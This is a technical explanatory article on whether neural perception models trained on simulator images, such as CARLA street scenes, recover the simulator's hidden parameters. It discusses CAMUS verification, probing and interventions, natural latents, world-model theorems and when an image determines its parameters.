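# Whether a perception model trained on simulated data recovers the simulator's hidden parameters

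## What does it mean for a model to recover a simulator's parameters?

A simulator is a program that turns a description of a scene into an observation of it, usually an image. The description is a list of settings, called parameters. For a street, these might include the road layout, the weather, the camera angle, and the number and positions of pedestrians. Developers of self-driving cars use simulators such as CARLA and NVIDIA's Drive Constellation because real driving data is slow and expensive to collect, and because a simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand.

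A perception model works in the other direction. It is a neural network, a program with internal numbers that training adjusts using many examples. It receives only the image, not the settings behind it, and from the pixels it has to produce whatever its task requires, such as a command to brake, an estimate of a distance, or a yes or no. Researchers in several fields have asked whether a network trained on simulated images nonetheless comes to hold those settings somewhere inside it, but they have not all meant the same thing by the question.

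Let S be the set of all parameter settings, X the set of images and Y the set of possible decisions. The simulator is a function g from S to X, so a setting s yields the image x = g(s). The model is a function f from X to Y. For example, if s places one pedestrian twelve metres ahead of the car in light rain, then g(s) is an image of that scene, with perhaps two million pixels, and f(g(s)) should be "brake". A realistic simulator can have thousands or millions of parameters, so s is usually much longer than in this example.

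### The CAMUS argument

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani et al., 2019) uses this notation to address a problem in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Its running example is a car that must not run over pedestrians. A proof would have to cover every image that contains a pedestrian, in any weather and from any camera angle, and nobody can define that set. Any grid of coloured pixels is an image, but few such grids make sense, and no formula picks out the ones that contain people. Starting from a single image doesn't help either, because a procedure that could report without error how many pedestrians an image contains, and where, would itself be the perception system that needs verifying.

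With simulated images the obstacle disappears, since each image comes with the settings that produced it, and the settings fix exactly where every pedestrian is. A safety property then takes the form

for every s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds,

where Φ is a condition on the settings and the decision together, such as "if s places a pedestrian in the car's lane within twenty metres, the decision is to brake". The proof now ranges over S, which engineers can write down, and no longer over an undefinable part of X. The guarantee shrinks accordingly: it covers pedestrians as this simulator draws them, and does not extend by itself to people on real streets.

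Girard-Satabin and colleagues also claim that, to produce its decisions, the model f has "to abstract back a part of S from X". They give no proof, but the reasoning is short. The right decision depends on the pedestrian's position, which is an entry in s. The model receives only x, so a model that decides correctly must somehow have worked back from x to that entry. The claim covers only "a part of" S. A model that only brakes does not need the colour of the pedestrian's coat, and for some tasks the part it needs could be very small.

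The formal framework does not lean on this claim, because it turns recovery into a requirement. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in the 2020 conference version of *CAMUS*, split the model into two modules, as the first version had done. A perception module p maps the image to an estimate of the parameters, and a reasoning module r maps that estimate to a decision, so that f(x) = r(p(x)). The strict requirement on perception is

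p(g(s)) = s for every s in S.

Run the simulator, give the picture to p, and p must return exactly the settings that went in. A relaxed version tolerates a small error:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s in S,

where the double bars stand for some chosen measure of the distance between two settings. With ε at half a metre, p may place the pedestrian at 11.6 metres when the true figure is 12, provided that r can cope with errors of that size. Engineers can also drop parameters that do not matter, such as image noise or decorative detail, and ask only for the number and positions of the pedestrians. Under the relaxed requirement, the authors add, the simulator need not be one-to-one.

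The authors acknowledge that training a single network end to end, from pixels to driving command, can be much more efficient than splitting the task between p and r. They accept the lower efficiency for the sake of proof, much as safety-critical programming bans some convenient constructs. The split also allows reuse. Engineers prove p once, and when the car moves to a country with other traffic rules, they re-prove only r, which works on far smaller inputs. The evidence is slight, since the one experiment verified a small network on black-and-white images of at most 7 by 7 pixels. CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020), a notice from the French institute behind the work, left a full-scale system for the next stage.

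### From the output to the inner layers

CAMUS requires p to output the parameters, so anyone can compare them with the settings that went into the simulator. An end-to-end model instead outputs a steering angle or a braking command. If it has recovered the pedestrian's position at all, the position is somewhere in the intermediate computation. A proof that the model's decisions are correct would not show whether it had recovered the position.

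A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and the list a layer produces from an image is its representation of that image. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) ask whether a simple function can extract a simplified description of the world behind the image from one layer's representation. They add two conditions to rule out trivial cases. The description counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the raw input, and as "emergent" only if no equally simple function can extract it from the output. The perception module in CAMUS fails the second condition by design, since its output is the description. A network that only decides whether to brake could satisfy both. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*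 (2025) similarly defines understanding a data-generating process as approximately inverting it, which means recovering its latent variables (a common name for a simulator's parameters) from the data.

Some researchers require more of a "representation" than a list of activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the word's meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and sorts them into three levels: internal states that carry information about something, states that carry it in a form the rest of the system could use, and states that the system does use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that a state can represent a thing only if it can also misrepresent it. Machine-learning researchers commonly use the loosest sense and call any layer's activations a representation. This is practical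 because they can then test separately whether the same activations meet each of the stricter conditions.

### Probes, R² and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known parameter from a representation, while the network under study stays frozen. The simulator supplies the parameter values, so nobody has to label the scenes by hand. For example, a researcher might generate ten thousand street scenes, record the activations at one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the pedestrian's distance from those activations. If the formula also predicts the distance in scenes not used in the fitting, the distance is decodable from that layer. In a linear probe, the formula is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

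For a quantity such as distance, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the true values).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. If the distances in the test scenes have a standard deviation of ten metres, an R² of 0.96 corresponds to a typical error of two metres. That error is an average over scenes, whereas the ε in CAMUS is a worst case. A probe that is exact in 999 scenes and thirty metres out in one still scores about 0.991, even if that one scene is the one with the accident.

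An intervention can test whether a model uses a representation to produce its output, which a probe cannot. The researcher changes the representation, runs the later layers on the altered activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would have if the parameter had changed. One common form copies activations from a scene with a pedestrian into a scene without one. If the model then brakes even though the road is empty, the copied activations affect its decision.

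### Five senses of recovery

"The model recovers the pedestrian's position" can therefore mean at least five things, listed here roughly from weak to strong.

1. The information is present: moving the pedestrian from the left kerb to the right one changes the activations, so that some procedure, however complicated, could work out the position.
2. A probe can decode it: a small network, trained on the activations, places the pedestrian about twelve metres away in an image it has not met before.
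3. It is laid out linearly: a fixed weighted sum of the activations gives the pedestrian's distance.
4. The model uses it: overwriting "twelve metres" with "sixty metres" in the activations stops the car from braking.
5. It holds for scenes outside training: all this still works for a pedestrian in a snowstorm, or in a town that the training images never showed.

Mere presence is a weak requirement because the raw image already contains the position in this sense. By a basic result of information theory, no later processing can add information about s that the image lacks. Layers can only keep or lose that information, but they can make it easier to decode. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry the identity of the objects in view but need much more processing before a linear decoder could read it.

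Whether a parameter can be decoded from a layer depends on the probe used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that a flexible enough probe may compute the parameter itself or exploit noise, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the layer. A probe may also fail simply because it is too weak. Restricting the probe to weighted sums reduces the risk of a misleading success. It also tests for a format that the network's next layer can use directly, since that layer typically begins by computing weighted sums too.

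A model can ignore a parameter that is easy to decode and use one that is hard to decode, so use does not simply follow easy access in the list. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, further trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count squares and rectangles in synthetic pictures. In the final layers, probes read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations between pictures did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same kind of swap flipped the answer. Validity outside training is not quite a further step in the list either, since one can test it for each of the other four.

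In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the answers differ from one parameter to the next. They used CARLA to generate images that differed in only one way: whether a pedestrian was present, how many there were (none to four), which side of the road the pedestrian was on, or whether the pedestrian was walking left or right. They then fitted linear probes throughout six small vision-language models, which are networks that answer questions about images in words.

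Probes detected the pedestrian's presence almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres and less well at 30 to 50. They could not read walking direction satisfactorily from any layer when the researchers averaged the activations over the whole image. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts separately, probes could read it to some extent at five metres from the middle vision layers of some models. Whether a parameter looks linearly encoded can thus depend on how one summarises the activations. The researchers also shifted the activations along the direction that a presence probe had found, and a model that had described a person crossing a country road then described the road with nobody on it. Probes for presence and count that were fitted on CARLA images mostly worked on real street photographs too. Presence thus does well by every criterion at close range. But the researchers used existing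 models and did not train them on CARLA's images, so the study illustrates the five senses of recovery better than it shows what training on a simulator produces.

### Why the answer matters for auditing

An auditor who sees only good driving scores may have little reason to suspect that a policy fails to predict what other vehicles will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed simulated driving policies for the future positions of nearby vehicles. One type of policy covered 99% of the distance to its goals, but the policies they examined in near-collisions often failed to predict the other vehicle's position in time. When the researchers corrected mistaken predictions inside the models, the car's plan, as decoded by a second probe, moved towards a safer path. The policies received data about vehicles and roads directly, so the study is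 more about prediction than perception.

What such an audit can conclude depends on which sense of recovery its evidence supports. Decodability is enough to find out whether a model encodes something sensitive, and Barez and colleagues list this among the proper uses of probes. They list judging a model's safety from probe results among the improper uses. Showing that the car brakes because of the pedestrian requires an intervention, since a probe may rely on features that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features used by both a probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number used only by the probe. An audit on simulated streets supports conclusions about real streets only if the readout still works there.

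A probe may read a model's internals correctly and still add nothing to what can be learned from the model's inputs and outputs. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained a probe on the internal planning representation of VAD, a driving planner. The probe flagged frames in which the planned path would stray more than two metres on average from a human expert's. It reached an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success) of 0.868. A monitor that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal representation did not improve its score. This test favours the second monitor because the planned path is part of the definition of the error. But that monitor also did better at predicting contact with the edge of the road,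 which depends on map data it lacked, scoring 0.818 against the probe's 0.780.

Internal evidence has a clearer advantage in locating a fault. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish "perceptual" failures, in which the activations don't linearly encode the needed parameter, from "cognitive" failures, in which a probe can read the parameter but the model still answers wrongly. From outside, both look the same, because in each case the car misses a pedestrian. An engineer would fix a perceptual failure by improving the vision layers or their training images, but for a cognitive failure would have to examine how later parts of the model use the encoded pedestrian.

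## Does good performance require recovering the parameters?

Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that how much of the parameters a model must recover depends on its task. A short derivation gives the minimum, which for some tasks is a single bit.

### What a perfect score forces

Let t(s) be the right answer for setting s. For the braking model, t(s) is "brake" whenever s puts a pedestrian in the car's lane within twenty metres. A model with a perfect score satisfies

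f(g(s)) = t(s) for every s in S.

Now cut the network at one of its layers. Write h(x) for the representation at that layer and q for everything after it, so that f(x) = q(h(x)). Take two settings, s₁ and s₂, with different right answers, and suppose the layer produces the same activations for both. The later layers then receive identical numbers and produce identical outputs, so at least one of the two outputs is wrong. A perfect model therefore obeys

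if t(s₁) ≠ t(s₂), then h(g(s₁)) ≠ h(g(s₂)).

This holds at every layer on the path to the output. If some connections skip a layer, h must also include what they carry. The score doesn't imply anything stronger, because a layer that kept only t(s) would still allow a perfect score. The condition also doesn't determine how easily a probe could read the difference.

The toy experiment in *CAMUS* uses a task that requires the network to keep very little information about the image. A script places one-pixel obstacles on a black-and-white image, and the network should raise an alert if any obstacle lies in the bottom half. A 4×4 image has sixteen pixels, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible images. An image needs no alert only if the bottom two rows are all black, which leaves the top eight pixels free to form any of 2⁸ = 256 patterns. The other 65,280 images need an alert. One bit is enough to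 represent the answer, so a network can perform perfectly without keeping the number of obstacles, their positions or anything about the top half of the image.

Two tiny networks show how much freedom this leaves. A common type of unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of white pixels in the bottom two rows. The first network has one such unit:

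a = max(0, 1 − n), alert = 1 − a.

The second has two:

a = max(0, n), b = max(0, n − 1), alert = a − b.

With three obstacles in the bottom half, the first network's unit holds 0, while the second network's units hold 3 and 2. Both networks output 1, an alert, and both are right on all 65,536 images. A linear probe on the second network recovers the count n with an R² of 1. On the first network, no probe of any kind can exceed an R² of about 0.03 when all images are equally likely, because the unit encodes only whether the bottom half is empty. Since the two networks give the same output on every image, no test of the outputs could show which one encodes the count.

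### Tasks that force more

A network that must output the number of obstacles in the bottom half has nine possible answers, 0 to 8, so every layer has to keep nine groups of images distinct. If it must output which pixels the obstacles occupy, there are 256 possible answers. In both tasks, the network can still discard information about the top half. The perception module in *CAMUS* is the extreme case because it must output all of s, so t(s) = s.

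Driving tasks fall in between. Suppose a car must pass exactly one metre to the left of a pedestrian who stands u metres to the right of the lane's centre. The car's correct position is then t = u − 1 metres to the right of centre. Since u can be computed from t, every layer must separate every two values of u. If the score tolerates steering errors of up to ε, one output can serve two pedestrian positions only when they lie within 2ε of each other, so the layers must separate all positions further apart than that. With several pedestrians along the road, a path that passes each at the exact margin determines all their sideways positions.

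A looser rule requires the network to recover much less about the pedestrian's position. Suppose the car must stay at least one metre from the pedestrian and can move up to one metre to either side of the centre. If the pedestrian is 0.8 metres left of centre, the car has to pass at least 0.2 metres right of centre. If the pedestrian is 0.8 metres right of centre, the car has to pass at least 0.2 metres left of centre. No single steering answer is safe in both scenes, so the layers must separate them. But passing 0.9 metres right of centre is safe whether the pedestrian is 0.8 or 0.5 metres left of centre, so the network may treat those two scenes as the same. In general, a task forces a layer to separate two settings only if no single answer is acceptable for both. "Avoid the pedestrian" may therefore require the network to recover little more than which side of the road the pedestrian is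 on.

### Imperfect scores and shortcuts

Below a perfect score, even this minimum can fail. A program that raises an alert for every 4×4 image is right 99.6% of the time, and it separates nothing. (Its score would drop to 50% on a test with equal numbers of alert and no-alert images.)

Gaps in the training images also weaken the requirement, because the derivation applies only to the settings included in the score. Suppose a simulator draws a zebra crossing in every scene with a pedestrian in the lane, and in no other scene. A network that detects only the stripes will brake correctly in all of these scenes without recovering anything about pedestrians, but it will not brake for a person who steps out between parked cars where there is no crossing. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that gives right answers on the training task but is unreliable elsewhere.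 Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, cite the finding that standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people classify them by shape.

Their own experiments test which feature a network learns when two features predict the label equally well. They created 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on subsets in which two of the features both predicted the label perfectly. When those features were shape and colour, linear probes on the trained AlexNet decoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers less well than before training. When they were shape and texture, probes decoded shape better. The features ranked in the same order by how well probes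 could decode them from untrained networks, so these networks seem to learn whichever feature is already easiest to decode.

Networks may rely on an easy clue even when doing so lowers accuracy. In a further experiment, without images, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network two clues to the label. The hard clue was right 90% of the time, but using it required the network to work out whether a combination of inputs was odd or even. The other clue was easy to extract, and the network relied on it more even when it was right only 80% of the time. The network had only 256 training examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models, but a designer cannot assume that a network will use the most reliable parameter available.

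Simulators partly solve this problem because their users choose the settings. If the simulator places pedestrians independently of crossings, stripes no longer predict the right answer, and a network that relies on them scores worse.

### What prediction forces: natural latents

The derivation assumes only that a model gives correct answers. A model that must also predict its data may need to recover more of the parameters. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one model's hidden variable must be contained in the other's.

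When the data is split into two parts, X₁ and X₂, a variable mediates between them if they are independent once its value is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. A variable is redundant if either part alone determines it. The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant variable. A variable with both properties is called a natural latent.

Their example of a biased die fits the simulator question well. A program picks a bias and then rolls the die 1,000 times. X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the rest. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also nearly redundant, because either batch alone gives a close estimate of it. If sixes come up with probability 0.3, the standard error is about 0.02. Suppose a neural network is trained on such rolls until it predicts them as well as someone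 who reasons explicitly about a biased die. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal essay on the same theory, explains that any activations that mediate between the two batches must approximately encode the bias, regardless of how the rest of the network is organized. Those activations may encode other things as well.

The exact version has a short proof. For any fixed value of the mediating variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are any two quantities computed from them separately. The redundant variable has the same value whether one computes it from X₁ or from X₂. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the redundant variable has exactly one value for each value of the mediating variable.

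In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of the theorem for that case. They measure the deviation from the exact conditions as entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In their worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that face. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they treat the die rolls as two batches rather than a thousand separate observations.

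An image classifier does not meet these conditions. The theorem about the two models applies only if both assign the same probabilities to the data, but a classifier outputs a label and assigns no probabilities to images. Its training also doesn't require its activations to mediate between parts of the picture. In the 4×4 example, if the script colours each pixel independently, the parts share no information, so even a constant mediates between them. A driving policy that outputs steering commands does not meet the conditions for the same reasons.

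The theorem also covers only some kinds of parameter. Fog shows in both the left and right halves of a street image, so its density could be a natural latent between them. A pedestrian on the left kerb does not show in the right half at all, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that pedestrian's position. Natural latents do not always exist, even approximately.

A network that predicts the later frames of a video from the earlier ones comes much closer to recovering the parameters. Its predictions depend on the earlier frames only through its internal state, so if those predictions match the true probabilities, that state mediates between the earlier and later frames. The state must then encode anything that can be determined from the earlier frames alone and also from the later frames alone, such as the density of the fog or the colour of a parked car that stays in view. This is recovery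 only in the weakest sense, that the information is present. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a variable X₁ always mediates between itself and another variable X₂, so a plain copy of the earlier frames would satisfy the theorem.

### What varied goals force

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an agent that is competent at many goals. The agent's world has a finite number of states, with at least two actions available in each. The probability P of moving from state s to state s′ after action a does not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal it receives is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a set of alternative sequences, and the goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts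 as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

From the choices of such an agent, one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method is to offer the agent bets. For example, to estimate how often hard braking on a wet road leads to a skid, we give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then brake hard on the wet road 100 times with at most k skids, or press a red button and then do the same with more than k skids. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. At k = 0 it presses red, and as k rises it eventually switches to green. If it switches around k = 20, the probability of a skid is about 0.2. For a true probability of 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula bounds the error at 0.06 for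 goals of depth 101 and at 0.006 for depth 10,001.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The result requires long sequences. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, no procedure can extract any information about the transition probabilities from it, even if it is optimal at all such goals. An image classifier is even further from the conditions of the main theorem, since it receives no goals and its answer does not affect which image comes next. A typical driving policy acts over many steps, but its only goal is to progress along a route without collisions, and the theorem requires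 competence at a range of goals. A policy can score highly on that one goal and still have large gaps, as did the driving policies that Jeon and colleagues probed.

Even for an agent that qualifies, the theorem would not settle whether a perception model recovers its simulator's parameters. It assumes that the agent sees the full state, so the agent does not have to infer the parameters from pixels. The theorem shows that the rules by which states change can be recovered from the agent's choices, without looking at any activations. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

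Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes some of the assumptions. The theorem still holds if the agent acts partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and if it receives only observations that depend on the hidden state. It holds even where every state produces the same observation, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. An agent that bets correctly on events it cannot see must have their probabilities built into its choices, though it may never find out whether it has won. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes notes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For a camera-based model, the result therefore depends on the kind of goal. "Stay a metre away from every pedestrian" refers to hidden states, while "keep the lane markings in the middle of the image" refers to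 observations.

Both theorems thus support a conditional form of the *CAMUS* claim: what the model has to contain depends on what it is required to do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise requires only that a world model capture the properties relevant to its purpose.

### What trained networks keep anyway

A network may encode more information than its task requires. Hong and colleagues reported in 2016 that probes could decode properties unrelated to an object's category from networks trained on natural images, and other groups found the same. It was less clear whether training had built up this information or merely failed to erase it.

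Hermann and Lampinen tested this by training networks to classify shape, texture or colour, this time with the three features varying independently, and comparing linear probes before and after training. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. In a second set of images, which showed large letters made up of small copies of another letter, probes on the same layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training on one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, although the others stayed above chance. So training partly suppressed the features the task did not require, and much of the information that remained about them was already there before training.

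Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, ran a larger test with a simulator. They used the 3D graphics engine ThreeDWorld to render 1.3 million images of single objects in random positions and poses against random backgrounds. The objects came from 548 models in 117 categories. For each image they recorded the object's horizontal and vertical position, its distance, three angles of rotation, its category and the specific model. They trained separate networks on different parts of this list, such as a network for distance with a single output.

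Xie and colleagues tested whether a network learns to ignore a parameter that varies in the training images but is not part of the correct answer, or comes to represent it better. They trained some networks to estimate distance, position or rotation on images from all 117 categories, and others on the same number of images from just one category. They then fitted linear probes for category to both groups, using 2,000 new images that covered the full range. In the middle layers, category was easier to decode from the networks trained on all 117 categories, although none of these networks had received category labels. They found a similar result for position when they compared the normal images with a set in which the object was always in the centre.

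The one exception was in networks trained to name the category, where variation in position made position easier to decode in the middle layers but harder in the last two. A network can therefore build a representation of an unneeded parameter in its middle layers and drop it near the output, as the derivation allows.

A network that estimates distance might also represent category because an image's pixels depend on several parameters at once. A child 1.1 metres tall at 10 metres and an adult 1.76 metres tall at 16 metres take up the same height in an image, so the network has to tell them apart. It could do this, for example, by recognising the proportions of a child's body. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about rotation, which they define relative to a standard view of each object, so a network has to identify the object to work out how far it has turned. They find it harder to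 explain why networks trained only on position also came to represent category.

Hermann and Lampinen found that unneeded features became harder to decode than in an untrained network, but in Xie and colleagues' networks, category was usually much easier to decode than in untrained ones. The difference may come from the images. The colour of a flat shape is available in the pixels from the start, so training can only preserve or degrade it, whereas the category of a 3D object seen from any angle takes several layers to work out. The comparison between one category and 117 shows that varied images improve the representation of category, but part of the gain may come from exposure to more kinds of shape, whatever the task.

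Even a parameter that the network needs can account for little of the variance in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained networks reported both features perfectly on new lists. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

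Two causes account for most of the gap. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the representation. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. The other is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its traces over many directions in the activations. When the researchers also counted every pattern of the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared.

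The 5% does not measure how much the hard feature matters to the network. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answers about that feature, without changing its answers about the easy one, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. A researcher who plots only the directions of greatest variance, a common way to summarise activations, would see two neat clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one.

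Which features dominate can also depend on the network's design. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape at once. Colour took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, whose extra connections let information skip layers, shape took up the most, even though both types learned colour fastest. With three objects per image and simpler labels, shape no longer dominated in ResNets.

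Xie and colleagues also found that networks trained on different parameters have very similar early and middle layers. Their similarity score gives more weight to directions of high variance, so two networks can score as similar because they share a few dominant features, even if they differ on a parameter that only one of them needs. The probe results are better evidence that a network represents a particular parameter.

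## When does an image determine the parameters behind it?

A network can retain more information about an image than its task requires, but it cannot recover a parameter that the image does not determine, even if it is larger or trains for longer. The simulator therefore limits what any model can recover, whatever its task.

### Compatible sets and the tolerance lemma

For an image x, the compatible set C(x) contains every setting that the simulator turns into x:

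C(x) = {s in S : g(s) = x}.

If a parked van hides a stretch of pavement, for example, the compatible set includes settings with nobody behind the van, with one person near its front wheel, and with three people near the back.

A short lemma states when a perception module p can meet the relaxed requirement in *CAMUS*:

some p has an error of at most ε for every s in S if and only if every compatible set fits inside a ball of radius ε.

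A ball of radius ε is the set of all points within distance ε of some centre. If p meets the requirement, then C(x) fits inside the ball of radius ε around p(x), because all settings in C(x) produce the same image x and the single estimate p(x) must be within ε of each of them. Conversely, if every compatible set C(x) fits inside a ball of radius ε, we can define p(x) as the centre of that ball. Every setting belongs to the compatible set of the image it produces, so p is never off by more than ε.

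The same reasoning is standard in the study of physical systems. Mula and Somacal (2026), in *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation*, apply it to reconstructing the state of a system from a few sensor readings. The best worst-case error for a given reading is the radius of the smallest ball around the states that match it. This radius is at least half the distance between the two matching states that are furthest apart, and at most the whole distance. Mula and Somacal note that the centre of the ball, which is the estimate that achieves this error, is hard to find in practice and need not be one of the matching states, so it may be a state that the system cannot be in. The lemma shows only that a good p exists, and a network may fail to learn it even when every image determines its parameters.

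With ε = 0, the requirement becomes p(g(s)) = s, which can hold only if the simulator is one-to-one. Girard-Satabin and colleagues remark that the relaxed version does not need this property, which is true when the ambiguities are small. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers two centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. Moving a pedestrian by a few millimetres may therefore leave the image unchanged, but a tolerance of half a metre is much larger than that difference.

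The remark fails for the pedestrian behind the van. If the hidden stretch of pavement is five metres long, two positions five metres apart produce the same image, so any p is wrong by at least 2.5 metres for one of them. The number of pedestrians is ambiguous too. Training cannot produce a module that meets a half-metre tolerance on a simulator that generates such scenes. Allowing a tolerance weakens the one-to-one condition but still places a condition on the simulator.

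Engineers could require p to report only visible pedestrians, or give it frames from before the van blocked the view. They could also set the requirement on the car's decision instead of on p's output. By the same argument as in the lemma, a decision rule that is acceptable in every scene exists exactly when each image has a decision that is acceptable for all settings compatible with it. Slowing down beside the van is acceptable whether or not someone is behind it. A car can therefore be provably safe even in scenes where it is impossible to locate every pedestrian from the image, as long as its perception module can report that part of the street is out of view.

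### Distance from a single camera

van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, give two formulas for the distance to an object in a photograph. The first uses its apparent size. A camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, shows an object of height H at distance Z with an image height of

h = fH / Z.

With f = 1,000, an adult 1.8 metres tall at 20 metres and a child 0.9 metres tall at 10 metres are both 90 pixels tall in the image. If height is the only evidence and these are the only two possibilities, a guess of 15 metres minimises the worst-case error, and it is wrong by 5 metres either way. If any height between 0.9 and 1.8 metres is possible, the distance could be anything from 10 to 20 metres, and the smallest worst-case error is still 5 metres.

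The second formula uses the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is level and stands at height Y above flat ground, that point appears

y = fY / Z

pixels below the horizon. For a camera 1.5 metres up, the adult's feet are 75 pixels below the horizon and the child's are 150 pixels below it. The image now determines the distance, and with it the person's height.

This answer depends partly on assuming a flat street and a level camera at a known height, which the image did not supply. If the simulator also varies the camera's height, the ambiguity returns. From a camera 0.75 metres up, the child at 10 metres appears 90 pixels tall with feet 75 pixels below the horizon, exactly as the adult at 20 metres appears from the higher camera. Tilting the camera by one degree shifts the picture by about 17 pixels, so a network that assumes a level camera would place the adult at about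 16 or 26 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt. Recovering the parameters therefore depends partly on knowledge of the scene, and a developer who holds the camera fixed gives the network some of that knowledge without labelling anything.

van Dijk and de Croon examined which of the two cues a trained network uses. They took MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from a single image, and pasted cars into photographs from KITTI, a collection recorded from a moving car. When they changed only a pasted car's vertical position, the estimated distance changed roughly as it should. When they changed only its size, the estimate did not change at all. The network corrected for camera tilt, but only in part: when they shifted the horizon by cropping the images, the horizon implied by the network's depth map moved about 71% as far. It had apparently absorbed a typical camera position from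 its training images, which works well as long as the camera stays where it was.

Other regularities are weaker than a fixed camera. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) found that in photographs with depth measurements, when one object was clearly lower in the picture than another, it was the closer one in 76.3% of cases. Vision-language models follow this cue even where it misleads. In rendered scenes where the lower object was further away, one model picked the closer object only 7.4% of the time. A regularity with exceptions makes some settings in the compatible set more likely than others, but it does not remove any of them.

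### Symmetry, order and noise

Some ambiguities come from symmetry rather than distance. A plain round bollard looks the same however far the simulator turns it, so its compatible set includes every angle. A square crate with identical sides has four possible orientations. If the angle affects nothing else in the scene, it is sensible to drop the parameter or count all equivalent angles as the same answer.

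When the orientation does matter, another sensor may help determine it. *BayesContact* (2026) describes a robot that estimates an object's position and orientation from a camera and then touches it. It reports that for visually ambiguous shapes, several separate orientations remained possible after the camera estimate, and contact then reduced the weight of those that did not fit. On one such shape, the method's orientation error was 73.4% lower than that of a Kalman filter, a standard method that tracks one best estimate and its spread.

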